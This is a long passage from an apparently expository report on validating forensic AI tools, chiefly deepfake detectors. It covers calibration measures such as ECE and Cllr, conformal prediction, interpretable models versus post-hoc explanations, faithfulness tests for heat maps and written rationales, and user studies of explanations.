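The ECE's other weakness is that it depends on how scores are grouped into bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors can cancel out within a bin. Suppose one bin holds 100 clips scored at 0.82, of which 92 are fake, and 100 scored at 0.98, of which 88 are fake. The average score and the share of fakes are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though every score in it is off by 0.10. Very narrow bins can instead overstate the error. If each bin holds a single clip, the share of fakes in it can only be 0 or 1, so a perfectly calibrated score of 0.5 appears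 to be off by 0.5.

No choice of bins solves this completely. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the squared version of the ECE from a finite sample without further assumptions about the tool. An assessor who reports an ECE should therefore give the bins and show the diagram. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that the ECE also barely changes when the tool makes a rare but disastrous error. If the bins stay fixed, one clip in 1,000 can change the ECE by at most about 0.001, however confident and wrong the tool was about that clip.

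### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Forensic scientists usually evaluate LRs with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which began in speaker recognition in 2006. It gives each test pair a penalty and averages the penalties separately for the two kinds of pair:

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

For a same-source pair, the penalty is 0.01 if the LR is 100, 0.14 if it is 10, and 1 if it is 1. An LR below 1 wrongly favors different sources, and the penalty grows as the LR falls, to 1.58 at 0.5 and 6.66 at 0.01. A perfect tool has a Cllr of 0, and a tool that always returns an LR of 1 has a Cllr of 1.

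| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| LRs for same-source pairs | 100, 10, 0.5 | 100, 10, 0.01 |
| LRs for different-source pairs | 0.01, 0.1, 2 | 0.01, 0.1, 100 |
| Cllr | 0.58 | 2.27 |

Both tools point the wrong way on two of the six pairs, so they have the same error rate at a threshold of 1. Tool A's misleading LRs are weak, but Tool B's are so strong that a court would do better with no tool than with Tool B.

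A high Cllr can mean that the tool ranks the pairs badly or that its numbers are too strong or too weak. Assessors separate the two with the pool adjacent violators (PAV) algorithm. PAV uses the known answers to assign the best possible LRs to the pairs while keeping the tool's ranking, except that it merges neighbours that are in the wrong order. The Cllr of these LRs, called Cllr-min, is the loss due to discrimination. The rest of the tool's original Cllr, called Cllr-cal, is the loss due to calibration.

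For Tool A, the only pairs in the wrong order are the same-source pair at 0.5 and the different-source pair at 2. PAV gives both an LR of 1 and leaves the other four pairs with no penalty, so Cllr-min is 0.33 and Cllr-cal is 0.25. For Tool B, PAV gives only two LRs, 0.5 and 2, which result in a Cllr-min of 0.92 and a Cllr-cal of 1.35. Recalibrating Tool B would stop it from doing harm but leave it only slightly better than no tool. Six pairs are far too few for a real test, and with small samples PAV makes discrimination look better than it is.

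Nobody has a good rule for how low a Cllr must be. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated LR systems. The values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.662 for face comparison, and they may depend more on the dataset than on the method. None of the DNA publications reported a Cllr. *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation* set its pass mark at 0.16 because an existing method had achieved that on the same data, which at least ties the standard to a known alternative.

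Cllr also penalises misleading evidence equally in both directions, although a court may consider strong evidence against an innocent person worse, and it assumes even prior odds. To see how a system performs at other prior odds, forensic scientists draw an empirical cross-entropy plot (also abbreviated ECE). *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) includes one for a system that compares glass fragments. The system's Cllr was only 0.0225, of which about 0.007 was calibration loss. Yet at prior odds of about 1 to 1,000 or lower, it did no better than assigning every pair an LR of 1.

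### Cllr on fake faces and fake voices

Guo and colleagues validated their deepfake detector with Cllr. They divided a standard collection of videos into separate sets for training the detector, selecting it, converting its scores to LRs and testing the result. The flexible kind of curve they used for the conversion produced a few LRs between 1,000 and ten billion for scores between 0.4 and 0.6, a range with hardly any data. They therefore limited the LRs to between about 1/230 and about 98. If 1% of images were fake, an image with the highest permitted LR would be about as likely to be fake as real.

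Cllr was 0.036 on the images used for the conversion but 0.290 on the test images, although both sets came from the same collection. Of the 0.290, 0.163 comes from poor discrimination and 0.127 from poor calibration. The abstract presents the fall from 0.290 to 0.163 as the benefit of calibration, but 0.163 is the Cllr-min, which PAV calculates using the test answers. A laboratory using the system on new images should expect a Cllr closer to 0.290, and only if the images resemble the collection. On five other collections, the AUC fell from 0.983 to between 0.621 and 0.783, and when the AUC is low, recalibration alone cannot repair the likelihood ratios.

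Calibration on the wrong data is a problem for fake-audio detectors too. Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026), in *WeDefense*, tested two detectors on ASVspoof5, a collection of genuine and synthetic speech:

| Cllr | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Before calibration, on the evaluation data | 5.919 | 1.279 |
| After calibration, on the evaluation data | 0.914 | 0.564 |
| After calibration, on the data used to calibrate | 0.538 | 0.076 |

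Before calibration, both detectors did worse than always reporting an LR of 1. Calibration helped a lot, but the second detector's Cllr was still over seven times as high on the evaluation data as on the data used to calibrate it. An average can also hide poor performance for some people. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) cites a study of a speaker-recognition system that did well overall but had a much worse Cllr for a minority of speakers.

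### Letting the tool decline

A tool can also return no answer on hard items and leave them to the examiner. A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between coverage, the share of items the tool answers, and risk, its error rate on those items. Suppose a detector makes 100 errors on 1,000 clips, and 60 of them are among the 200 clips with the least confident scores. If the tool declines those 200, its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. If it declines the 500 least confident, which contain 90 of the errors, the rate falls to 2%.

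The curve depends only on how the tool ranks its answers, so a badly calibrated tool can still have a good curve. The curve also leaves out the examiner's errors on the items the tool declines, which are harder than average. In the example, the tool would have been wrong on 30% of the first 200 items it declined.

Conformal prediction sets the rule for declining so that it comes with a guarantee. The tool returns a set of possible answers, and the set contains the correct one at least, say, 90% of the time. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) describes the usual recipe. For a deepfake detector with 99 calibration clips, it goes as follows:

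1. For each calibration clip, calculate a misfit score, which is one minus the probability the detector gave to the correct answer.
2. Sort the 99 misfit scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new clip, keep every answer whose misfit score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the detector gives a new clip a 0.87 probability of being fake, "fake" has a misfit of 0.13 and stays in the set, while "genuine" has a misfit of 0.87 and is removed. At a probability of 0.60, both answers stay and the clip goes to the examiner. The guarantee holds even if the detector's probabilities aren't calibrated. If the new clip is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally likely, its misfit score has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Without ties, the set has between a 90% and 91% chance of containing the correct answer.

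The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over all clips and possible calibration sets, so it may not hold for fakes or for clips with a single answer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 clips get both answers, which always include the correct one. The other 400 could contain 100 errors, an error rate of 25%, without violating the guarantee. Or suppose 10% of clips are fake, and the tool's answers include the correct one for 95% of genuine clips but only 45% of fakes. Coverage still averages 90%. The assessor should therefore report coverage separately for fakes and genuine clips, as well as the error rate among single answers.

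If the share of fakes in that last example rises to 50%, coverage falls to 70%, even though the detector performs as well as before on each kind of clip. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage also fell below the target when the mix of diagnoses or the images themselves changed. If the new mix is known, reweighting the calibration cases to match it can restore the guarantee.

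Unknown changes are harder to handle. In a case study on COVID-19, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) aimed for 90% coverage and got 83.6% to 99.9% on validation data, but 12% to 100% after the data had changed. Another version of the method adjusts the cutoff as correct answers come in, but it guarantees only average coverage over a long stream of cases (*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, 2025). This version recovered the coverage in the COVID-19 study, but its sets were much less informative. It would also be hard to use in forensic work, where the examiner may never learn the correct answer.

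### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool rank fakes above genuine items, or same-source pairs above different-source pairs? | AUC or Cllr-min | Whether the stated numbers are right |
| Do stated probabilities match what happens? | Reliability diagram and ECE | Whether the tool can tell the cases apart |
| How close are stated probabilities to the truth at this base rate? | Brier score | How the tool would do at another base rate |
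| Do the LRs help or mislead? | Cllr | Which LRs are wrong, and in which direction |
| How many errors remain if the tool declines some items? | Risk-coverage curve | What the examiner does with the declined items |
| Does the set of answers contain the correct one often enough? | Conformal coverage | Errors among single answers and within subgroups |

For evidence in court, the most useful of these measures is a Cllr calculated on pairs that resemble the case, split into its two parts and published with the LRs. A newsroom whose tool shows probabilities needs a reliability diagram and a Brier score calculated on material with roughly the same share of fakes as its own. If the tool can decline items, courts and newsrooms also need to know how many it declines, because that determines how much work is left for people.

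## Checking an explanation against the model

An accurate, well-calibrated tool may still give no reason for its verdict in a particular case, and an examiner who has to defend a result such as "fake, 0.87" in court will want one. Developers can either build a model that people can read directly or add an explanation to an unreadable model afterwards. An added explanation may describe the model incorrectly, so it needs to be tested separately.

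### Models that people can read

Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, call a model interpretable if people can trace its decisions step by step. One of their examples is a point score from New Mexico for the risk that an arrested person will commit a new crime:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
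| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A 21-year-old with a pending charge and one misdemeanour conviction gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points out of 13. A defence lawyer can check the sum, correct a wrong age and point out that the formula ignores the current offence.

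Reading a model can also expose a mistake that an accuracy test would miss. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model gave asthma patients a lower risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively and more of them had survived. Test patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed this pattern, but sending asthma patients home because of their low predicted risk could have killed them. The developers could see the asthma term in the model and remove it.

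Short rule lists are readable in the same way, though Sankaran warns that even simple kinds of model become unwieldy with many terms. For images, some neural networks compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, called prototypes. Garrett and Rudin describe one that recognises a red-bellied woodpecker by its bright red cap. A person can see which parts the network matched, but a neural network still calculates how similar they are, so the method is less transparent than a point score.

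Adding an explanation does not change the original model. A heat map colours the regions of an image that supposedly mattered, feature weights give each input a number, and generated text describes the reasons.

### Garrett and Rudin's case

Garrett and Rudin want courts to presume that any AI in a criminal case should be interpretable, and to make the government justify exceptions. Their earlier article, *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023), applies this to DNA mixtures, face recognition and predictions of reoffending. They argue that a defendant can't challenge a calculation nobody can follow, and that mistakes in its inputs go unnoticed. Officials in Broward County, Florida, apparently used the wrong version of a risk score called COMPAS for years. They think adding explanations doesn't solve this, because different methods often explain the same output differently. Many heat maps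 only highlight the edges in an image, whether the output is right or wrong.

Garrett and Rudin argue that most modern methods are about equally accurate on tabular data, such as ages and counts of convictions. They are responding to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Studies of reoffending have repeatedly found that very small models predict as well as complex ones. One theory is that when an outcome depends heavily on chance, many different models predict it about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

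They concede that neural networks are currently the best technique for raw images, sound and text. Their evidence that interpretability need not reduce accuracy with such data includes a 2019 study in which a prototype network classified objects such as birds as well as opaque networks did. Anyone can point to a woodpecker's red cap, but *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) reports that deepfake detectors increasingly use high-frequency traces that have no particular location. The accuracy claim is therefore well supported for point scores but much less so for deepfake detectors.

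### Whether validation can replace understanding

Defenders of opaque tools answer that a court needs to know how often a tool is wrong, which testing can establish without anyone understanding the tool. New York's highest court took roughly this view in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). It accepted secret DNA software because it found the evidence of reliability and the scientific acceptance sufficient, even though the developer had taken part in many of the validation studies. The blog post *black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), by an auditor of algorithms, argues that running a system's full historical data shows how it treated actual people. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) adds that human experts also rationalise their decisions afterwards and still perform reliably. PCAST accepted fingerprint examination on evidence from testing, although nobody can trace an examiner's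 judgement step by step.

However, validation can go badly wrong. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-generated photographs in online shopping reviews. On products it had never seen, it scored 0.9999 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of fakes it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. But the genuine photographs were WebP files and the fakes were JPEGs. When the researchers re-saved the fakes as WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had mostly learned to recognise file formats.

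A better validation test exposed this problem, although Garrett and Rudin could still cite it as a reason to distrust validation. Their example of New York City's DNA program supports disclosure more than it supports interpretable models. Experts found serious flaws in the program after a federal judge ordered the city to disclose the code, and, as Garrett and Rudin acknowledge, the program was secret rather than inherently unreadable.

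There is little reason to accept an opaque model for a risk score based on tabular data. For images or recordings, an opaque tool may be the most accurate one available, and justifying its use then depends on validation under conditions like those of the case. A heat map shown with the tool's output adds nothing to that validation unless someone has tested the map too.

### Deletion and insertion

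An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. It can be plausible without being faithful. A deepfake detector's heat map centred on a politician's lips looks convincing because people expect fakers to alter the lips, but the detector may have reacted to the file's compression.

The deletion test removes the regions a heat map marks as important and checks whether the detector's score falls:

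1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by the heat map.
2. Replace the top region with a neutral fill, such as a blur, and run the detector again.
3. Repeat with the next region until none are left.
4. Plot the score against the share of the image deleted, and measure the area under the curve.

A smaller area is better, because it means that the score fell early. Suppose a detector gives a face a 0.90 probability of being fake, and two heat maps rank its four equal regions in opposite orders:

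| Regions deleted | Map A (mouth, eyes, hair, background) | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Area under the curve | 0.375 | 0.65 |

The area for Map A is 0.25 × (0.90/2 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10/2) = 0.375. Map A is more faithful by this test.

The insertion test starts from a completely blurred image and restores the regions in ranked order, so a larger area is better. Map A's scores are 0.10, 0.50, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90, with an area of 0.65. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.275 for Map A and −0.275 for Map B.

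A deletion test also needs a comparison with deleting in a random order. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion area of 0.081 for heat maps from Grad-CAM, a popular method based on the network's internal signals, and 0.211 for random deletion.

Both tests assume that the score changes because evidence has disappeared or returned. But a face with a black rectangle over the mouth is unlike anything in the detector's training data, and the rectangle itself may change the score. If any black rectangle sends the score in the example straight to 0.10, Map A and Map B both get an area of 0.20, so both look excellent and the test can't distinguish between them.

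*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports a similar result for breast MRI scans. With black fill, Grad-CAM's deletion area was 0.347 and that of a random order was 0.355. With attention masking, which leaves a region out of the network's calculation instead of painting over it, the areas were 0.336 and 0.512. Attention masking only works for transformers, a type of network that processes an image in patches. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. Their table suggests a narrower conclusion, since the same two methods came top with all four kinds of removal, and the main change was in how clearly they beat the random order.

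The results also depend on the detector. Kuturin and colleagues tested 15 ways of making heat maps on their final detector, using blur as the fill. Twelve beat a random order on locally edited photographs and eight did on fully generated ones. On an earlier detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, none beat a random order. No version of Grad-CAM showed an advantage on the final detector, although Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods on the MRI scans. A laboratory therefore has to test heat-map methods on its own detector rather than choose one from published rankings.

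Heat maps may be least faithful where the detector is weakest. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) compared fakes from 20 generators and found a correlation of 0.94 between how well a detector recognised a generator's fakes and how faithful its heat maps were for those fakes. An examiner who uses the map to catch the detector's mistakes may therefore find it uninformative in those cases.

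### Removing features and retraining

Retraining the model avoids the problem of unnatural images, because the new model sees masks throughout its training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this procedure, known as ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester masks, say, the top 30% of every image according to the heat maps, trains a new model on the masked images and measures its accuracy. The tester then repeats the process, masking a random 30% instead. If the heat maps found the important regions, accuracy should fall much further with their masks than with random ones.

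But the retrained model isn't the one the examiner uses. Suppose the original detector uses only the mouth, but the eyes contain the same trace of fakery. A faithful map would mark the mouth. With the mouth masked, the retrained model would use the eyes instead and lose no accuracy, so the map would appear to have failed. ROAR measures how much information was available only in the masked regions, not whether the original detector used those regions.

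The order of removal also affects the results. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that some methods do well when testers remove the most important features first but badly when testers remove the least important first. ROAR also requires the training data and retraining the model fully for each point on the curve, so a laboratory that has bought a commercial detector usually can't run it.

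### Randomising the model's weights

An easier check is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and see whether the heat map changes. The tester makes a map of the same image before and after the replacement and calculates the rank correlation between the two maps. A correlation near 1 means that the map depends on the image and hardly at all on the trained model. A map that only traces edges would fail this check.

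The sign-language study also ran this check. After the researchers randomised the last layers of the network, the maps became almost uniform and no longer followed the hand.

Passing this check is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a map made of fresh random numbers would also pass. The check is useful for rejecting maps, but a map that passes still needs to do well on deletion or a similar test.

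### Scoring a map against a known manipulation

When researchers make a fake by editing part of a genuine image, they know which part changed and can measure how well a heat map covers it. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that in 82% of correctly classified fakes, at least one of two maps overlapped meaningfully with the manipulated region, and presents this as evidence of transparency. But using two maps makes an overlap more likely, and manipulated regions are often in the middle of the face, where almost any map would overlap them.

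Kuturin and colleagues compared their heat maps with two simple maps made without using the detector, one marking the image's edges and the other its centre. They counted how often each map's strongest point fell inside the edited region. The edge map's strongest point was inside it on 65% of the photographs, and the centre map's on 56%. The best explanation method that gave a usable map for every photograph scored 60.5%. A random map scored only 7.5%, so comparing the methods with that map alone would have made them look much better.

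The overlap test assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the detector uses the region the faker changed. If the detector reacts to something outside that region, a faithful map will score badly. One method in the same study beat a random order on deletion but overlapped with the edits less than a random map did. Editing tools also change pixels outside the specified region. For one tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside it.

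The overlap test doesn't apply to a fully generated image because the image has no genuine part for comparison. In other cases, good overlap can show an examiner where to look, but it doesn't explain why the detector classified the image as it did.

### Whether the tests agree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are sufficiency, which asks how much of the score remains when only the named region is left, and comprehensiveness, which asks how much the score falls when that region is removed. Suppose a face's mouth and eyes contain the same trace of fakery and its jaw contains a different one:

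| Regions left in the image | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|
| Mouth, eyes and jaw | 0.9 |
| Mouth only | 0.5 |
| Jaw only | 0.2 |
| Eyes and jaw | 0.9 |
| Mouth and eyes | 0.5 |

One explanation highlights the mouth and another highlights the jaw. Keeping only the mouth preserves more of the score than keeping only the jaw, so the first explanation scores higher on sufficiency. Removing the mouth doesn't change the score, because the eyes contain the same trace, but removing the jaw lowers it by 0.4, so the second explanation scores higher on comprehensiveness.

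Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on what the explanation claims and on the setting where people use it. If an expert tells a court that the detector would not have flagged the image without the jaw, the relevant test is to remove the jaw and run the detector again. If the expert claims that the mouth alone was enough, the test is to remove everything except the mouth.

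Faithfulness measures also give different results in practice. *DocXEval* (2026) compared them on models that read documents. One measure had rank correlations of around 0.5 to 0.65 with others, while two measures had no correlation with the rest. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a measure that builds a predictor from the explanation and tests it on new data. For the same dataset and model, its rankings correlated at only 0.45 with those of an established measure.

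*DeepFaith* (2025) offers a proof that, under certain conditions, one explanation can be the best possible on ten measures at once. The proof fixes how the tester alters the input and measures the effect, but real tests differ in both. Even when the measures agree on the best explanation, they may rank imperfect ones differently.

An assessor should therefore decide what the explanation is meant to show, choose the matching test before seeing any results, and report the results for at least two fills, compared with the best simple map. Kuturin and colleagues found on their earlier detector that one family of maps had an advantage when the fill was a blur but a disadvantage when it was an average colour. A map that does well on the test may still not help its users, since *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that faithfulness scores predict practical usefulness poorly.

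### Written reasons for a verdict

Some newer detectors use language models that can examine an image and write out reasons for the verdict, for example that the shadow under the chin falls the wrong way. An assessor has to check whether each reason is true of the image and whether it influenced the verdict.

Some explanations contain false statements. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites studies in which models confidently described distortions that weren't in the image. It also cites evidence that models can reach correct verdicts through shortcuts in the test data while their explanations describe facial flaws.

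To address the first problem, Kundu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *FORGE*, describe a system that comments on particular regions, such as the eyes or mouth, so that an investigator can check each comment against the image. They report that tests on regions and studies with people confirm the explanations' faithfulness. Checking a comment against the image shows whether it is true, but not whether it explains the verdict. A detector could correctly describe a misshapen ear even if it based its verdict on compression traces.

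Testing whether a detail cited in an explanation affected the verdict requires changing that detail. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated this for models that answer questions about pictures. Their procedure identifies the visual details cited in the explanation, edits them with an image generator and asks the question again. If a cited detail mattered, the answer and explanation should change. On 120 examples, they found substantial gaps between the reasons in the explanations and what affected the answers. The procedure would be harder to use on a deepfake detector, because an image generator that repairs a suspicious shadow also adds synthetic pixels, which could raise the detector's score.

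*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) reports a more direct test on a related task, recognising emotions in faces. The researchers removed individual facial movements, such as a raised brow, from a model's internal representation. Text from an ordinarily trained explainer stopped mentioning the removed movement only 6% of the time. The explainer had learned which movements usually occur together and with which emotions, so its text kept including them whether or not the model had used them. When the researchers constrained the text to depend on the internal representation, it reliably left out the removed movement.

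Training can also improve a model's explanations while barely changing its verdicts. *Omni-Fake* (2026) trained a deepfake detector with rewards for both. Removing the reward for explanations made them substantially worse but hardly changed detection. Better-sounding explanations are therefore poor evidence that a detector decides differently or better.

*Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that training a detector to write its reasons before its answer seemed to affect how it decided and slightly improved its performance, but the researchers couldn't establish the mechanism. This effect doesn't show that any particular sentence the detector writes is a true account of how it reached its verdict. An examiner can use the text as a list of things to check in the image, but shouldn't present it to a court as the detector's reasons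 unless someone has tested the detector by intervention.

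## Testing explanations on the people who use them

A heat map can match the model's workings perfectly and still be useless to an examiner who misreads it. Explanations therefore have to be tested on people to find out whether they understand them and make better decisions with them. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do.

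| Level | Who takes part | Example for a deepfake heat map | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A deletion test | Whether the explanation has a formal property, such as faithfulness |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people, on a simplified task | Volunteers see the map and guess the detector's answer | Whether people can understand this kind of explanation |
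| Application-grounded | Experts, on the real task | Forensic examiners judge images with and without the map | Whether the map improves the decisions it is meant to support |

Testing explanations without people costs little, but it measures only a proxy for usefulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly for kinds of models already validated in tests on people, for immature methods, and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Simplified tasks with volunteers let a researcher study one question in isolation, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure, but the volunteers lack an examiner's knowledge and habits.

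Testing explanations with experts doing the real task gives the strongest evidence but costs the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the tool's explanations with ones people write. If a colleague's note to "look at the left ear" helps an examiner more than the heat map does, the heat map needs more work.

### What to ask people

Forward simulation tests whether people can predict the tool's output. The tester shows participants some examples, then gives them new cases and asks what the tool will answer. Participants have to predict the tool's answer even when they think it is wrong.

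*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) did this with New York apartment prices. After 10 practice apartments, participants saw 12 new ones. For each, they guessed a statistical model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate. If a participant guessed $1.0 million and the model predicted $1.2 million, the simulation error was $200,000. The researchers measured how closely participants followed the model by the gap between their own estimates and its predictions.

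In counterfactual simulation, participants see a case, the tool's output and the explanation, and say what would have to change in the case for the output to change. In a version that is easier to score, the tester proposes the change and participants predict the output. For example, the tester might ask whether a detector would still label an image as fake if the mouth were blurred, and then run the detector on the blurred image. Knowing that the image is fake isn't enough to answer, because blurring the mouth could change the detector's output even though the image is still fake.

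A test of whether people can find the tool's errors needs cases that the tool gets wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ended their experiment with two unusual apartments, which had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced both apartments far too high. Such a test also needs cases that the tool gets right, because otherwise a participant could get a perfect score by rejecting every answer.

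The easiest method is to ask people to rate how well they understand the tool, for example from 1 to 5. Their ratings measure how clear the explanation seemed, but people can be confident about an explanation they have misunderstood.

### Correcting a prediction score

Someone who guesses between two possible answers will predict the tool's output correctly half the time. The usual correction puts guessing at 0 and perfect prediction at 1:

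corrected score = (p − g) / (1 − g)

Here p is the share of correct predictions and g is the share expected from guessing. A score of 70% becomes 0.40 with two possible answers and 0.60 with four.

This doesn't correct for people who already know the right answer to the case. Suppose a detector is right on 80 of 100 images. A participant who can spot every fake but knows nothing about the detector will predict 80 of its answers just by giving the true ones:

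| Participant | Score on the 80 images the detector gets right | Score on the 20 it gets wrong | Overall score | Average of the two rates | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true answer | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Partly understands the detector | 85% | 65% | 81% | 75% | 0.50 |

Averaging the rate for the detector's right answers with the rate for its wrong answers shows the difference between knowing about the images and knowing about the detector, which is not visible in the overall scores of 80% and 81%.

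People can score well at predicting the tool's answers without understanding it, either by giving the true answer each time or by always giving the tool's most common answer. To rule out both strategies, the tester can use equal numbers of correct "fake" answers, wrong "fake" answers, correct "genuine" answers and wrong "genuine" answers. Either strategy then scores 50%. The tool is wrong much more often in such a test than in use, so the test is suitable for measuring understanding but not reliance. The tester also needs a control group that sees the same cases without explanations, to measure how much the explanations improve the score.

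### Simple models in full view

Three experiments published between 2018 and 2021 compared these measures with what people then decided. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied only how they presented the apartment model. It used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or just its predictions. All participants saw the same facts about each apartment, and the two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

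People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model. Seeing the eight-feature formula made the model harder to predict than seeing no formula. But people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model's predictions were more accurate than the participants' final estimates.

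For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the model's formula gave estimates closer to its inflated price than people who didn't. The result was the same with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out the layout, and the difference essentially disappeared.

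The participants were lay people paid a flat fee, so they had little reason to study a formula for long. A defence lawyer checking whether a point score used the wrong age has more time and a stronger motive, so these results don't refute Garrett and Rudin's case for readable models. But the results make it risky to assume that a judge who can read the score will notice when a defendant is an unusual case.

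### Predicting the tool and making the decision

If people who predict a tool's answers well also decide well with it, a quick prediction test could replace a slow trial of real decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, using 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients. It was right 75% of the time, and its mistakes included identifying churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Its explanations showed either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

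In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them had the AI's advice and explanations.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by, when predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by, when deciding | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
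| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the two kinds of explanation, but people deciding for themselves resisted wrong advice better when the explanation showed similar meals. Yet they preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients, and rated their understanding of the two about equally. Neither prediction scores nor ratings would have identified the explanation that helped people catch errors.

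However, the prediction test was weak. Participants saw each meal's true fat content, so anyone who ignored the explanations and gave the true answer would have scored 75%, well above the 64% they achieved. On meals with a faulty explanation, they scored about 40%. If the AI's answer was wrong on just those meals, the corrected score is only about 0.12. Neither explanation had taught people much about the AI, and a better prediction test might have shown a difference between them. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a proxy task that nobody has checked against real decisions, but some proxy might still work.

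### Accepting right and wrong advice

Before 2020, several studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one, people identified deceptive reviews with 51% accuracy, the AI with 87%, and the two together with 75%. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the AI would have produced the same improvement.

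The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, one of the researchers prepared a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones.

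On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the highlighted words reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

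The book reviews were an exception: highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found the reviews it got wrong easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. The researchers also tried presenting arguments for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with the answers it was unsure of but were no more accurate overall.

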